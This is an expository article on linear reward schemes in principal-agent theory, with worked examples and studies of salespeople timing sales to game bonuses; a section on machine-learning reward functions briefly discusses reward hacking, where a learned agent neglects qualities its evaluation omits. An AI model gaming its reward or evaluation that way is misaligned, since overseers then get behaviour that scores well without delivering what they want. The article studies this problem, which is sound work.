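# Linear reward schemes for agents whose possible actions are not all known

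## What a reward scheme is, and what its designer does not know

A reward scheme is a rule that turns a measured outcome into a reward for whoever produced it. Examples include a sales commission, a sharecropper's portion of the harvest, and the scoring rule an engineer uses to train an AI system. Economists call such rules contracts and have studied them since about 1970 as part of the principal-agent problem. In this problem, a principal wants something done and an agent does it, but the principal can base the reward only on the results.

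The simplest scheme that responds to results pays the agent a fixed fraction of the outcome. Such linear schemes are common, and economists long had trouble explaining why. Two lines of theory now offer reasons. Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, derived linear schemes for an agent who can adjust its effort over time. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, derived them for a principal who fears that the agent can take actions the principal doesn't know about, a fear familiar to engineers who train AI systems.

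### The designer, the agent and the scheme

Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* (2013) gives the example of a client who hires a consultant to solve a problem. The client can observe whether the consultant finds a solution and how good it is, but not how hard the consultant tries. Effort makes a good solution more likely, but the consultant may also find one by luck, or work hard and fail because the problem was too difficult. The same is true of a client and a lawyer, a patient and a doctor, or a board and a chief executive.

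The designer is the party who wants the outcome and sets the reward scheme. The designer first announces a scheme w. The agent, who knows all the actions available to it, then picks one. That action and chance together determine an outcome y. The agent receives w(y), and the designer keeps the rest, y − w(y). The action also has a cost c to the agent, such as time, money or boredom, measured in the same units as y, so the agent ends up with w(y) − c.

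Carroll represents an action as a pair (F, c), where F is a probability distribution over outcomes and c is the action's cost to the agent. These are the only features of an action that affect anyone's payoff. For example, "interview the client's customers" might become "a 90 per cent chance of an outcome worth 100, otherwise nothing, at a cost of 10". Leaving out the physical description lets the theory later cover actions that nobody has imagined, because any such action is still some distribution at some cost.

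Four more terms recur throughout the theory.

- A linear scheme pays w(y) = αy, where the share α lies between 0 and 1. With a share of one third, an outcome of 90 earns the agent 30.
- An affine scheme adds a constant, w(y) = αy + β. With a retainer of 5 on top of the third, the same outcome earns 35.
- A risk-neutral party cares only about the average amount, so 30 for certain is worth the same as an even chance of 60 or nothing.
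- Limited liability means that the payment can never fall below a fixed floor, usually zero. A consultant who produces nothing goes home unpaid but owes nothing.

If the consultant's action has an expected outcome of 90 and a cost of 10, a one-third share leaves the consultant with an average of 30 − 10 = 20 and the client with an average of 60.

Without limited liability, the designer could solve the problem of motivating a risk-neutral agent by selling it the whole project for a fixed fee. In the example the fee would be 80, so w(y) = y − 80. The agent would then bear every consequence of its choice and would pick the action that created the most value, while the designer collected 80, the entire expected surplus. But a consultant who failed would owe 80, and most consultants cannot or will not agree to that. Once payments have a floor, the designer has to give up part of the outcome to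 get any effort, and has to decide how to share it.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Textbook theory starts by assuming that the designer cannot observe the agent's action. A client, for example, sees the final report but not the hours spent on it. As Holmström (2016) points out in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the designer in the standard model still knows the agent's preferences and the probabilities of the outcomes of every action, and can therefore predict exactly what the agent will do under any scheme.

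Unknown actions are a worse problem. The designer is sure that the agent can take certain actions, called the known actions, but the agent may also have others that the designer cannot list. In Carroll's model, the designer can assign probabilities to the results of any given action, but not to which actions exist.

Mismeasurement is a separate problem, in which the designer may see the outcome perfectly well but still reward something other than what they want. Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that paid branch managers to sell existing customers more products. Some managers opened accounts in customers' names without telling them, and these accounts counted towards bonuses. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and its reputation was badly damaged.

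One episode can involve more than one of these three problems, and the Wells Fargo managers certainly acted unobserved. But the problems should be kept separate because their remedies differ. If y is what the designer wants, an unforeseen action that raises y benefits the designer, who keeps a share of the gain. When y is only a stand-in, such an action can raise the agent's reward without giving the designer anything of value. Lowering the agent's share weakens the temptation to do this but doesn't remove it. Carroll's results deal with hidden and unknown actions, and they assume that the designer wants what the scheme measures.

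### Why textbook schemes are complicated and real ones are simple

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example of an optimal scheme when the only thing the designer does not know is which action the agent takes. The agent has three possible actions, and the outcome can be worth 0, 1 or 7 to the designer.

| Action | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Cost to the agent | Expected outcome |
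|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| High effort | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 |

The best scheme pays 3 when the outcome is 7 and nothing otherwise. High effort then gives the agent 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and moderate effort gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Economists usually assume that an agent breaks such ties in the designer's favour, since a slightly higher payment would make the agent prefer high effort. The designer gets 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. A linear scheme gives the designer at most 3, which is what the designer gets when the agent receives half of the outcome.

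Why pay nothing for an outcome of 1, when the designer values it? Because that outcome is three times as likely under moderate effort as under high effort, and so it counts as evidence of slacking. Optimal schemes in general reward evidence of effort and not value produced. Holmström derives the rule for a risk-averse agent who chooses between low and high effort:

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(y)/f_H(y)]

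Here u is the agent's utility from money and u′ its slope, f_L and f_H are the probability densities of the outcome under low and high effort, and λ and μ are positive constants. The left side rises with pay. The outcome enters the right side only through the ratio f_L/f_H, which is high when the outcome is evidence of low effort. So pay falls whenever that ratio rises, even if the outcome is better. For example, in a business with good years and bad years, a fairly high result may suggest a good year and a lazy agent, while a lower one suggests a bad year and a diligent agent. The optimal scheme then pays more for the lower result.

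A scheme so closely fitted to the odds goes wrong when the odds, or the menu of actions, are slightly off. Add to the example one shortcut that the designer overlooked: it costs the agent nothing and produces 7 with probability 1/5, otherwise 0. Under the optimal scheme the shortcut brings the agent 0.6, which beats 0.5, so the agent takes it and the designer's expected payoff drops from 3.5 to 0.8. Under the half share the shortcut brings 0.7 while the known efforts bring 1, so the agent stays put and the designer still gets 3. (A different shortcut could tempt an agent on the half share too, so this is an illustration and no proof.)

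The economist James Mirrlees found the extreme case in the 1970s. When the outcome equals effort plus normally distributed noise, the designer can come as close as they like to the ideal result by paying a flat wage and reserving a drastic punishment for extremely bad outcomes, because outcomes that bad are overwhelming evidence of low effort. Limited liability would rule out the punishment, but *The Theory of Contracts* (Hart and Holmström, 1987) identifies a deeper flaw, that the scheme depends on knowing the agent's preferences and the noise distribution exactly. Holmström later traced the whole difficulty to an imbalance in the model, in which the agent chooses only its level of effort while the designer can set a separate payment for every possible outcome.

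Schemes in use are much simpler. Hart and Holmström observe that sharecropping rules are almost exclusively linear, although the risks farmers face vary greatly from place to place and the textbook model would prescribe a different curve for each. The cost of drafting intricate contracts must account for some of this simplicity, but they thought it was not the full explanation. They argued that a real scheme has to work across more circumstances than any standard model specifies, and that intricate schemes tend to perform worse the more options an agent has.

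Holmström and Milgrom also suspected this, writing in a passage Carroll quotes that it is "probably the great robustness of linear rules based on aggregates" that explains their popularity. They conceded that their own model did not make the point as well as they would have liked, and they doubted that any traditional Bayesian model, in which the designer assigns a probability to every possibility, could do so. Carroll's paper responds directly by dropping the probabilities over unknown actions.

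The remark remains a conjecture about why landlords and sales managers behave as they do. Theorems can show that linear schemes are robust, but not that people adopted them for that reason. Carroll prefers a loose version of the explanation, in which people who cannot write down their problem precisely settle for a scheme that does reasonably well across a range of rough models.

### Reward functions in machine learning

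In reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training AI systems, the system acts and receives a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour which earned high numbers becomes more likely. The reward function is the rule that produces the number. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), it assigns a value to every combination of a situation and an action. Like the principal, the engineer chooses only the rule and gets whatever behaviour scores well, and the same problems arise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons why reward functions miss their target: nobody can think of every contingency, careful design takes a lot of effort, and some of what the designer cares about is hard to write into the rule. In Wang and Huang's (2026) model, from *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite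 Evaluation*, if an evaluation covers only some of the qualities that the designer values, and the agent's behaviour responds at least partly to the evaluation, the agent puts too little effort into the qualities left out.

The resemblance has limits. A consultant has their own wants and takes the client's money as a means to them, whereas a learned agent, meaning an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on a reward function, has no prior interests for the designer to buy off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede this, but reply that a conflict of interest still appears as soon as the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. Payment also differs, because a client who pays 30 is 30 poorer, while an engineer who gives a reward of 30 loses nothing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) accordingly defines the designer's objective over the behaviour that rewards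 induce, excluding the rewards themselves. In the notation above, the designer's payoff changes from y − w(y) to y. Subtracting w(y) makes a generous share expensive in the economic models, so a result that depends on that subtraction may not hold in machine learning.

### The order of the steps

A designer who is considering a linear scheme can take the questions in this order:

1. Check the scheme against an agent that can watch results come in and time its effort.
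2. Work out what the scheme guarantees if the agent has unknown actions.
3. Choose the share, and count what the guarantee costs.
4. Decide whether to draw the share at random.
5. Use any further knowledge about the agent, and look for signs that a linear scheme is the wrong one.
6. Check that the measured outcome is the outcome wanted.
7. If the agent is a learned one, establish which of the results carry over to its reward function.
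8. Compare a linear reward with thresholded, capped and penalised ones.
9. Search for unanticipated actions before relying on the reward function.

The sixth check comes late only because it is easier to explain after the guarantee has been stated. Passing the first five checks does little for a scheme that fails the sixth, so a designer who doubts the measure should start with the sixth.

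## Check the scheme against an agent that can time its effort

A scheme that suits an agent who works once and then waits for the result may fail with an agent who works for months and sees results along the way. Salespeople know in the last week of the month how much they have sold, and a chief executive knows in November roughly what the year's profit will be, but the designer often sees only the total at the end.

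To check whether a scheme gives the agent a reason to time its effort, the designer can work out how much one more unit of outcome would earn the agent at each total it might have reached partway through. Under a linear scheme, the amount is always the share α. Under a bonus for reaching a target, one more unit earns the agent the bonus if it is one unit short, and nothing if it has already reached the target or can no longer reach it. If the amount varies, the agent has a reason to work harder at some times than at others, and to move results between periods if it can.

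### Mirrlees's cutoff scheme

Mirrlees's scheme, a flat wage backed by a drastic punishment, is close to perfect when the agent chooses its effort once. Suppose the outcome averages 10 if the agent works hard and 9 if it slacks, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in both cases. Before any punishment, working hard leaves the agent with one less unit of utility than slacking. The designer punishes the agent if the outcome falls below a cutoff. For hard work to be worthwhile, the punishment in units of utility times the increase in its probability from slacking must be at least 1.

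| Cutoff | Chance of punishment if working hard | Chance of punishment if slacking | Punishment needed (utility) | Expected loss of a hard-working agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 31,900 | 0.009 |

The designer has to compensate the agent for the loss in the last column, or the agent would turn the job down. That loss shrinks towards zero as the cutoff falls and the punishment grows. In the lecture notes *Moral Hazard*, Georgiadis calls the scheme the "shoot-the-agent" contract and points out that it beats every linear scheme in the one-shot model.

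Now suppose the outcome builds up over a year, as sales do, and the agent can watch the running total. With a cutoff of 5 and an expected total of 10, an agent who works normally reaches the cutoff about halfway through the year. From then on, as Georgiadis notes, it has no incentive to exert any effort.

A more ordinary example is the monthly sales bonus. Holmström describes a salesperson who is far from the target near the end of the month and holds back sales to get a head start on the next month's bonus. A salesperson who has already met the target may do the same. In both cases the firm gets the sales later without selling any more.

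### A two-period example

A small calculation shows what this can cost. A salesperson works for two periods and can make at most one sale in each. Effort e brings a sale with probability e and costs the salesperson 50e². The salesperson is risk-neutral and never has to pay the designer.

Suppose the designer offers a bonus of 80 for at least one sale. We can predict the salesperson's behaviour by working backwards from the end.

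- After a sale in the first period, the bonus is safe, so effort in the second period is zero.
- After no sale, the salesperson maximises 80e − 50e², which gives e = 0.8 and an expected gain of 64 − 32 = 32.
- In the first period, a sale is therefore worth 80 and a failure is still worth 32. The difference of 48 is all that motivates the salesperson, who chooses e = 0.48.

Expected sales are 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.8 = 0.896. The salesperson never makes two sales, so the chance of paying the bonus is also 0.896, and expected pay is about 72. A linear scheme that pays 44.8 per sale leads to effort of 0.448 in each period. Expected sales are the same, but expected pay is about 40.

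If the salesperson had to fix both periods' effort in advance, the bonus of 80 would lead to effort of 0.444 in each period, total expected sales of 0.889, and expected pay of about 55. Letting the salesperson see the first result before choosing effort for the second period raises expected pay by about 16 and adds almost nothing to sales.

A linear scheme is not always the best choice for a designer who faces such an agent. Suppose the bonus is 120 and the salesperson has to make two sales to get it. After a first sale, the bonus is large enough for the salesperson to make certain of the second, at a cost of 50 and a net gain of 70. After a failure, the salesperson gives up. A first sale is therefore worth 70, so the first period's effort is 0.7. Expected sales are 1.4, and expected pay is 0.7 × 120 = 84. A linear scheme has to pay 70 per sale to get the same expected sales, which costs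 98.

| Scheme | Expected sales | Expected pay | Cost of effort | Left for the salesperson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 for at least one sale | 0.896 | 71.7 | 28.2 | 43.5 |
| 44.8 per sale | 0.896 | 40.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| 120 for two sales | 1.4 | 84 | 59.5 | 24.5 |
| 70 per sale | 1.4 | 98 | 49 | 49 |

If each sale is worth 140, the two-sale bonus earns the designer 112, while the best linear scheme, which pays 70 per sale, earns 98. The bonus does better even though it wastes effort. The same total effort costs more here when it is uneven, and under the bonus it is 0.7 in the first period and then either 1 or 0. But the designer saves more than that by leaving the salesperson less surplus. The 70 that the salesperson stands to gain in the second period also rewards a sale in the first, so the designer doesn't have to pay for that sale separately.

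This advantage depends on limited liability. If the designer could charge an entry fee, they would end up paying only for effort, and the linear scheme would cost less, 49 compared with 59.5.

It also depends on knowing the cost of effort. If effort costs 75e², the two-sale bonus yields only 0.58 sales and earns the designer about 50, whereas the payment of 70 per sale still earns about 65. So an agent's ability to time its effort is a good reason to distrust a bonus at a low target, but it doesn't by itself prove that linear schemes are best.

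### How Holmström and Milgrom get a linear scheme

Holmström and Milgrom introduced an agent who acts in each of many periods and knows everything that has happened so far. Their designer is risk-neutral and can make the final payment depend on the whole history of results. In the simplest case, which Holmström describes in his lecture, the agent sells one unit or none in each period.

1. The agent has exponential utility, −exp(−r(pay − cost)), where r measures its dislike of risk. An agent like this demands the same premium for a given gamble whether it is rich or poor.
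2. The cost of effort is monetary, meaning that it comes straight off the agent's pay inside the utility function.
3. Because exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b), everything the agent has earned and spent so far only multiplies its remaining utility by a constant. It doesn't alter which choice is best.
4. The environment is stationary, so the same efforts, at the same costs, give the same chances of a sale in every period.
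5. In the last period, then, the designer's best offer is the best one-period scheme, whatever has happened before. The same is true of the period before that, and so on back to the start.
6. The best one-period scheme with two outcomes is a base payment and a bonus for a sale. Repeated over all periods and added up, it gives a fixed amount plus the bonus times the number of sales.

Strictly speaking, the resulting scheme is affine, but the literature calls it linear. The agent exerts the same effort in every period, and the order of the sales doesn't affect the pay.

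The model needed such special preferences because a good start could otherwise change later behaviour in two ways, which Edmans and Gabaix (2009) identify in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*. First, a richer agent may mind risk less, which exponential utility rules out. Second, a richer agent gets less out of each additional dollar, so a fixed bonus motivates it less if effort is as unpleasant as before. When the cost of effort is monetary, its burden shrinks along with the value of the bonus, so the bonus motivates the agent as much as before.

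Holmström and Milgrom then let the periods become very short. In the limit, the running total follows a Brownian motion, a continuous random path made up of countless small independent shocks. The agent controls the drift, the average rate at which the total rises, but not the size of the shocks.

Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, worked out what has to shrink for this to happen. If a year is divided into 100 periods, each period's possible profits are a tenth of their original size, and the agent normally shifts the probabilities by about a tenth as much. Expected profit per period is then about a hundredth of the annual figure, so the yearly total stays the same, as does the total variance. As the agent's influence on each period's probabilities becomes slight, the agent's effect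 on the variance disappears, leaving only the effect on the average.

At the end of the year, the total equals effort plus normally distributed noise, as in Mirrlees's setting. But because the agent can adjust its effort during the year, the designer only has to choose the slope and constant of a straight line.

The adjustment has to be continuous, though. Hellwig and Schmidt describe a model by Holger Müller in which the agent can change its effort only at fixed dates and each date's outcome is normally distributed. In that model, the designer can again come as close as they like to the ideal result with rare, severe punishments. Edmans and Gabaix add that this holds even if the dates are so frequent that the model is close to continuous time.

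### The size of the share

The best share follows from a short calculation. Write σ² for the variance of the total, c(e) for the cost of effort, c′ for its slope and c″ for the rate at which that slope rises. Under the scheme w(y) = αy + β, the agent values its position as much as a certain payment of

αe + β − c(e) − ½rα²σ²

The last term is what the agent would pay to be rid of the risk. The agent raises its effort until c′(e) = α. The designer expects to keep (1 − α)e − β. The constant β only moves money between the two, so the designer picks the share that maximises the sum, e − c(e) − ½rα²σ². A slightly higher share raises effort by 1/c″, and each unit of extra effort is worth 1 − α more than it costs. It also adds rασ² to the burden of risk. Setting (1 − α)/c″ equal to rασ² gives

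α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″)

Suppose c(e) = e²/200, so that c″ = 1/100, with r = 1/16 and a standard deviation of 20. Then rσ²c″ = 400/1,600 = 0.25 and the best share is 0.8. The agent chooses e = 80, at a cost of 32, and bears risk that it would pay 8 to avoid. That leaves a surplus of 80 − 32 − 8 = 40 to divide. A share of 1 would leave 37.5 and a share of one half about 34.4, so moderate errors in the share don't reduce the surplus very much. If the standard deviation doubles to 40, the best share falls to one half and the surplus to 25.

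The share α in this formula is below 1 only because the agent dislikes risk. With r = 0, the formula gives α = 1, and the designer sells the agent the whole project.

The scheme also doesn't account for limited liability. If the agent's alternative to the job is worth nothing, the designer in the first example sets β = −24, which amounts to an entry fee, and the agent owes money whenever the outcome is below 30. If the designer can't collect that money, this argument for linearity doesn't apply, and something like the bonus for two sales may be better.

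The formula has still been very influential, partly because it is easy to extend. Holmström and Milgrom later applied it to agents with several tasks, some harder to measure than others.

### Linear in counts, or linear in profit

With more than two possible outcomes, the six-step argument shows only that total pay is the sum of a payment for each kind of outcome times the number of times that outcome occurred. Hellwig and Schmidt call this linearity in accounts, where an account is a running count of one kind of outcome. Pay that is linear in accounts need not be linear in profit.

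Suppose that a day's profit can be 0, 1 or 2, and that the best one-day scheme pays 0, 0.2 and 1.5 respectively. If that scheme is repeated every day, two days at 1 earn the agent 0.4, while one day at 0 and one at 2 earn 1.5, although the total profit is the same. The agent's total pay is a linear function of the number of days at each profit level, but that is true of any one-day scheme repeated every day. A designer therefore learns very little from this linearity about whether to pay a plain commission.

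Holmström and Milgrom obtain the stronger result, linearity in profit, when the designer can observe only a total such as profit and not the separate accounts behind it. In continuous time, the agent can then produce any given expected total in whatever way takes the least effort, and the designer can't tell which way it chose. The agent therefore adjusts the accounts until one more unit of profit takes the same effort in each. Since the payment for each account has to match its marginal cost, the payment per unit of profit is the same for every account, and the scheme is a constant plus a share of total profit.

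Hellwig and Schmidt noticed that this argument doesn't carry over to discrete periods such as days or weeks, however short the periods are. A designer who sees the running total can subtract yesterday's figure from today's to get the day's result. Even the final total alone may be enough. If daily profit can be −1, 1 or an irrational number such as 0.3678…, the designer could work out from the digits of the sum how often each occurred, and write a scheme that used those counts. No real designer would do this, but a proof still has to rule it out.

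They excluded it by assuming that the designer sees only the final total and that the agent can destroy some of the profit before reporting it. Such an agent would never report a total if a smaller one paid more, so the designer may as well offer a scheme in which pay never falls as profit rises.

That condition rules out many schemes. In the example above, three days at 1 total 3 and pay 0.6, while a single day at 2 totals 2 and pays 1.5. An agent with a total of 3 would therefore discard one unit and present the other two as a single day at 2. Hellwig and Schmidt show that every nonlinear scheme that treats all days alike has this problem once there are enough days. A nonlinear scheme that treats days differently may still be slightly better than a linear one, but the possible gain shrinks to zero as the periods get shorter.

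For any margin of loss, however small, a linear scheme comes within that margin of the best scheme if the periods are short enough. It may need a tiny extra payment so that the agent still accepts the job. The result still assumes exponential utility, monetary cost and the stationary environment. Hellwig and Schmidt suspect that some other restriction on the designer's information could replace the power to destroy profit, but they don't prove it.

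The result also requires the total to be built from many small pieces. In related work that they describe, Hellwig shortened the periods without shrinking the possible profits in each. The total then moves in occasional jumps, and the best schemes remain far from linear. A designer can check fairly easily which case applies. Daily takings in a shop add up in small amounts, much as in the Brownian case, whereas the revenue of a team that wins two large contracts a year moves in jumps.

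### Does timing make linear schemes robust?

Holmström and Milgrom thought that linearity came "in part from the richness of the agent's strategy space", because an agent with many options can undermine a complicated scheme. Carroll, whose own theorem concerns actions the designer doesn't know about, disagrees and attributes linearity to the stationary structure. With exponential utility, the best incentives from any moment on don't depend on what came before, and a scheme with the same incentives at every moment is linear.

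Carroll is surely right about linearity in counts. Hellwig and Schmidt make a similar point, that manipulation of information has no role in the 1987 discrete model or in the continuous model where the designer observes everything. Steps 1 to 6 do not involve an agent that games the scheme.

The case for making pay linear in the year's total sales depends on stationarity. Suppose effort is twice as costly in winter, so that c(e) = e²/100. The share formula then gives 0.8 for summer and 2/3 for winter. A designer who saw the dates of the sales would want to pay less for a winter sale than for a summer one, so pay would no longer be linear in the year's total.

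Holmström and Milgrom have a better case for linearity in profit, however. There, the agent's freedom to shift effort between accounts, and in the discrete version to destroy profit, stops the designer from using a more intricate scheme. Manipulation also matters in the seasonal example. If the salesperson can date a winter sale to summer, the designer will pay the summer rate for it, which makes having two rates less attractive than it looked.

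But this robustness to manipulation assumes that the designer otherwise understands the agent very well. To calculate the share, the designer must know the agent's attitude to risk, the variance of the noise and the cost of effort. An action the designer did not expect would make the calculation wrong.

Edmans and Gabaix reach linear schemes with far less. They do it by changing the order of events. In each period the agent first sees the noise, such as the state of the market, and then chooses its effort. Suppose the outcome is e + ε and the designer wants effort e* whatever the noise ε turns out to be. The agent, knowing ε, will choose e* only if the slope of its pay at that outcome equals its marginal cost of effort:

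w′(e* + ε) = c′(e*) for every ε

The right side is a fixed number, so the scheme has the same slope at every outcome the noise can produce and is therefore a straight line. With the cost function e²/200 and a target effort of 80, the slope is 0.8, whatever the agent's attitude to risk and the variance of the noise. If the agent acted before seeing the noise, many curved schemes would also work, because the slope would only have to be right on average.

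This argument holds without exponential utility, normal noise or continuous time, and working backwards from the last period extends it to many periods. It assumes, however, that the cost of effort is monetary. If effort instead reduces the agent's enjoyment of its pay proportionally, the scheme raises pay by a fixed percentage for a given rise in output. Edmans and Gabaix suggest that this case describes chief executives, and conclude that the percentage change in their pay should be linear in the percentage change in the firm's value. In other cases the scheme may have to become steeper at high pay to offset the agent's declining interest in money.

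This result has limits too. The agent has to know the noise before acting, so the noise can't be measurement error, and noise after the first period can't have very fat tails. The designer also starts with a target effort and looks for the cheapest way to get it, which Carroll points out is a different problem from maximising the designer's own payoff. Edmans and Gabaix argue that the two problems nearly coincide for the head of a large firm, because the benefits of effort are so much larger than the executive's pay that the designer will always want the greatest productive effort. That seems reasonable for a chief executive, but it may not apply to a salesperson whose commission is a sizeable fraction of the sale.

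### What salespeople and managers do

The theory predicts that people on nonlinear schemes will shift the timing of their effort and results. Holmström cites two early studies as evidence that they do. Healy (1985) found that managers with bonus contracts adjusted their accruals, the accounting entries that determine which year a profit is recorded in. Oyer (1998) studied manufacturing firms, many of which pay salespeople and executives based on fiscal-year results. He found that sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year and lower at the beginning than in the middle, beyond what the ordinary business cycle would explain.

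In Oyer's data the rise and the fall were about the same size, which suggests that firms were changing the timing of sales rather than making more of them. But Oyer used company totals and didn't see the contracts. A total can also hide gaming, because a salesperson who brings orders forward may cancel out a colleague who holds them back.

*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) looks more closely at individual deals at a leading vendor of business software. The vendor's commission rate rose with sales, so a deal could earn its salesperson much more in one quarter than in another. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close. Larkin puts the cost of this mispricing at 6 to 8 per cent of the vendor's revenue. The scheme had no single target, but a rate that rose with total sales was enough to distort prices, as the check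 on the value of one more sale would predict.

Misra and Nair, in *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, studied a contact lens maker that later changed its pay scheme. They had complete sales and pay records for 87 salespeople over three years. The company based future quotas partly on past performance, which gives people a reason not to do too well. It also capped pay. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Misra teaches, salespeople who were too far from the quota or too close to the cap near the end of a sales period had little reason to be productive until the next period began. The pattern was so regular that the researchers could use it to predict a person's remaining sales.

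Misra and Nair built a model of this behaviour and used it to estimate sales under other schemes. They estimated that removing the quotas would be more profitable. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2011) reports that the company introduced a scheme without quotas at the start of 2009, and that revenue rose by 9 per cent, or about $12 million a year. Firms rarely test such predictions. However, this was only one firm, and comparing its revenue before and after the change can't fully separate the effect of the new scheme from that of other economic changes that year.

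Managers can also game their own quotas through the people they supervise. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used pay records from 244 firms to study sales managers who have quotas. A manager who is just short of quota has a personal reason to keep a poor performer on, or to lower that person's quota. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13 to 15 per cent of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

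The best-designed study in this group is a randomised experiment, although it tested how to present a bonus, not whether to offer one. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020) randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses either afterwards, as usual, or in advance, to be repaid if they missed their targets. Behavioural economists had expected the threat of a loss to raise productivity. The estimates are somewhat imprecise, but they suggest that paying in advance did sizeable harm, and the researchers found that stronger incentives to game the targets can cause such harm.

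Targets don't always have this effect. A Fortune 500 maker of office equipment paid its salespeople a commission on every sale, quarterly and annual bonuses for meeting quotas, and a higher commission once they passed the annual quota. Records for 2,570 of them from 1999 to 2001 show that monthly revenue per person rose by about $62,000 at the end of the year. The following month it was about $6,000 below normal, a dip too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the extra revenue therefore seems to have come from extra work. Salespeople with almost no chance of making the quota showed no sign of trying harder.

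One likely reason is that customers, not the salespeople, decided when to buy. Independent dealers who sold the same machines also had their best months at the ends of quarters, though their pay gave them no reason to. The scheme also gave some reward for every sale, whatever the total.

Frequent targets may help some people. *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* finds that bonuses within the year improve the results of weak performers by keeping them on pace for the annual quota. An agent that only maximises its expected pay would not need this help, so the models above leave out the benefit. A designer with a human sales force has reason to find out how much control the salespeople have over the date of a sale, and then to weigh the benefit against the losses seen at the software vendor.

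## Work out what the scheme guarantees when the agent has unknown actions

The share formula and the two-sale bonus both require the designer to know every action the agent can take and what each action costs. Often a designer is sure of only one or two actions. A client may know that a consultant can interview customers and produce a good solution, but not whether the consultant could also adapt an old report or hand the work to a student. The client then can't predict what the consultant will do, but can still work out the least they will get on average under each scheme and choose between schemes on that basis.

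### What a guarantee is

Carroll writes A₀ for the set of known actions and A for the agent's true set. Given a scheme w and a set A, the agent picks the action with the highest expected pay minus cost, and the designer receives an expected payoff V(w|A). The guarantee is the lowest such payoff over all the sets that the designer considers possible:

V(w) = inf V(w|A), over all sets A that contain A₀

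Here inf stands for infimum, the greatest lower bound. Carroll uses it instead of a minimum because the designer's payoff can sometimes get arbitrarily close to the worst value without reaching it. Both parties are risk-neutral, the lowest possible outcome is 0, and pay can't be negative. At least one known action must have an expected outcome above its cost, or the designer would have no reason to hire the agent.

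Soviet mathematicians used a similar criterion independently of Western economists. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) reports that Yu. B. Germeier published a theorem in 1971 on the "maximum guaranteed result" in games where one player's strategy is a rule that responds to the other player's choice.

### An example with one known action

Suppose a consultant's work is worth 0 to the client if it produces no solution, 60 if it produces a partial one and 90 if it produces a complete one. As in Carroll's consulting example, the client knows of one action with an expected outcome of 90 and a cost of 10, but here that action always produces 90.

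If the client offers a third of the outcome, the known action leaves the consultant with 20, as before. The consultant may have other options, but won't take one that leaves less than 20. Since costs can't be negative, any action the consultant takes must pay the consultant at least 20 on average. The client keeps two thirds of every outcome, twice what the consultant gets, and so receives at least 40 on average. The client can work this out without knowing anything about the other options.

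Suppose the client instead offers a bonus of 30 for any outcome of 60 or more. Under the known action, the consultant again gets 20 and the client 60. But perhaps the consultant can also adapt an old report, which costs nothing and gives a partial solution two times out of three. This also pays the consultant 20 on average, and if the chance is even slightly better than two thirds, the consultant will prefer it. The client's average payoff falls to 2/3 × (60 − 30) = 20.

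The bonus does worse because the consultant earns as much from a partial solution as from a complete one, while the client keeps only 30 instead of 60. Under the one-third share, the consultant can't earn more unless the client does too. The share also gives the client some protection if the consultant misjudges the options. If the consultant ends up with only 15 after costs, the client still gets at least 30.

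### How to calculate the guarantee of any scheme

The same reasoning works for any scheme and any set of known actions:

1. For each known action, calculate the agent's expected pay minus cost. The largest of these figures is the agent's assured payoff, U₀(w).
2. Among all probability distributions over outcomes that give the agent expected pay of at least U₀(w), find the one that leaves the designer with the least.

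The second step considers only one unknown action at a time, because only the action that the agent chooses affects the designer's payoff. It also ignores the cost of that action, because the agent would need a higher reward to choose a costly action, so the unknown actions that are worst for the designer have no cost.

With a finite list of outcomes, this is a linear programme, which means minimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Apart from requiring non-negative probabilities, there are only two constraints: the probabilities must add up to one, and expected pay must be high enough. Some worst distribution therefore uses at most two outcomes, so the designer can check the pairs by hand if the list is short.

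For a linear scheme even this is unnecessary. The designer keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit paid to the agent, so the guarantee is

V(w) = [(1 − α)/α] × U₀(w)

as long as U₀(w) is positive. This table applies the procedure to six schemes the client might offer the consultant.

| Scheme | Consultant's assured payoff | Client's payoff from the known action | A worst free action | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
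| One-third share | 20 | 60 | 60 for certain | 40 |
| Bonus of 30 for 60 or more | 20 | 60 | 60 with probability 2/3 | 20 |
| Bonus of 30 for 90 only | 20 | 60 | 90 with probability 2/3 | 40 |
| One-third share plus 5 | 25 | 55 | 60 for certain | 35 |
| Half share | 35 | 45 | 90 with probability 7/9 | 35 |
| Bonus of 10 for 90 only | 0 | 80 | 90 with a tiny probability | 0 |

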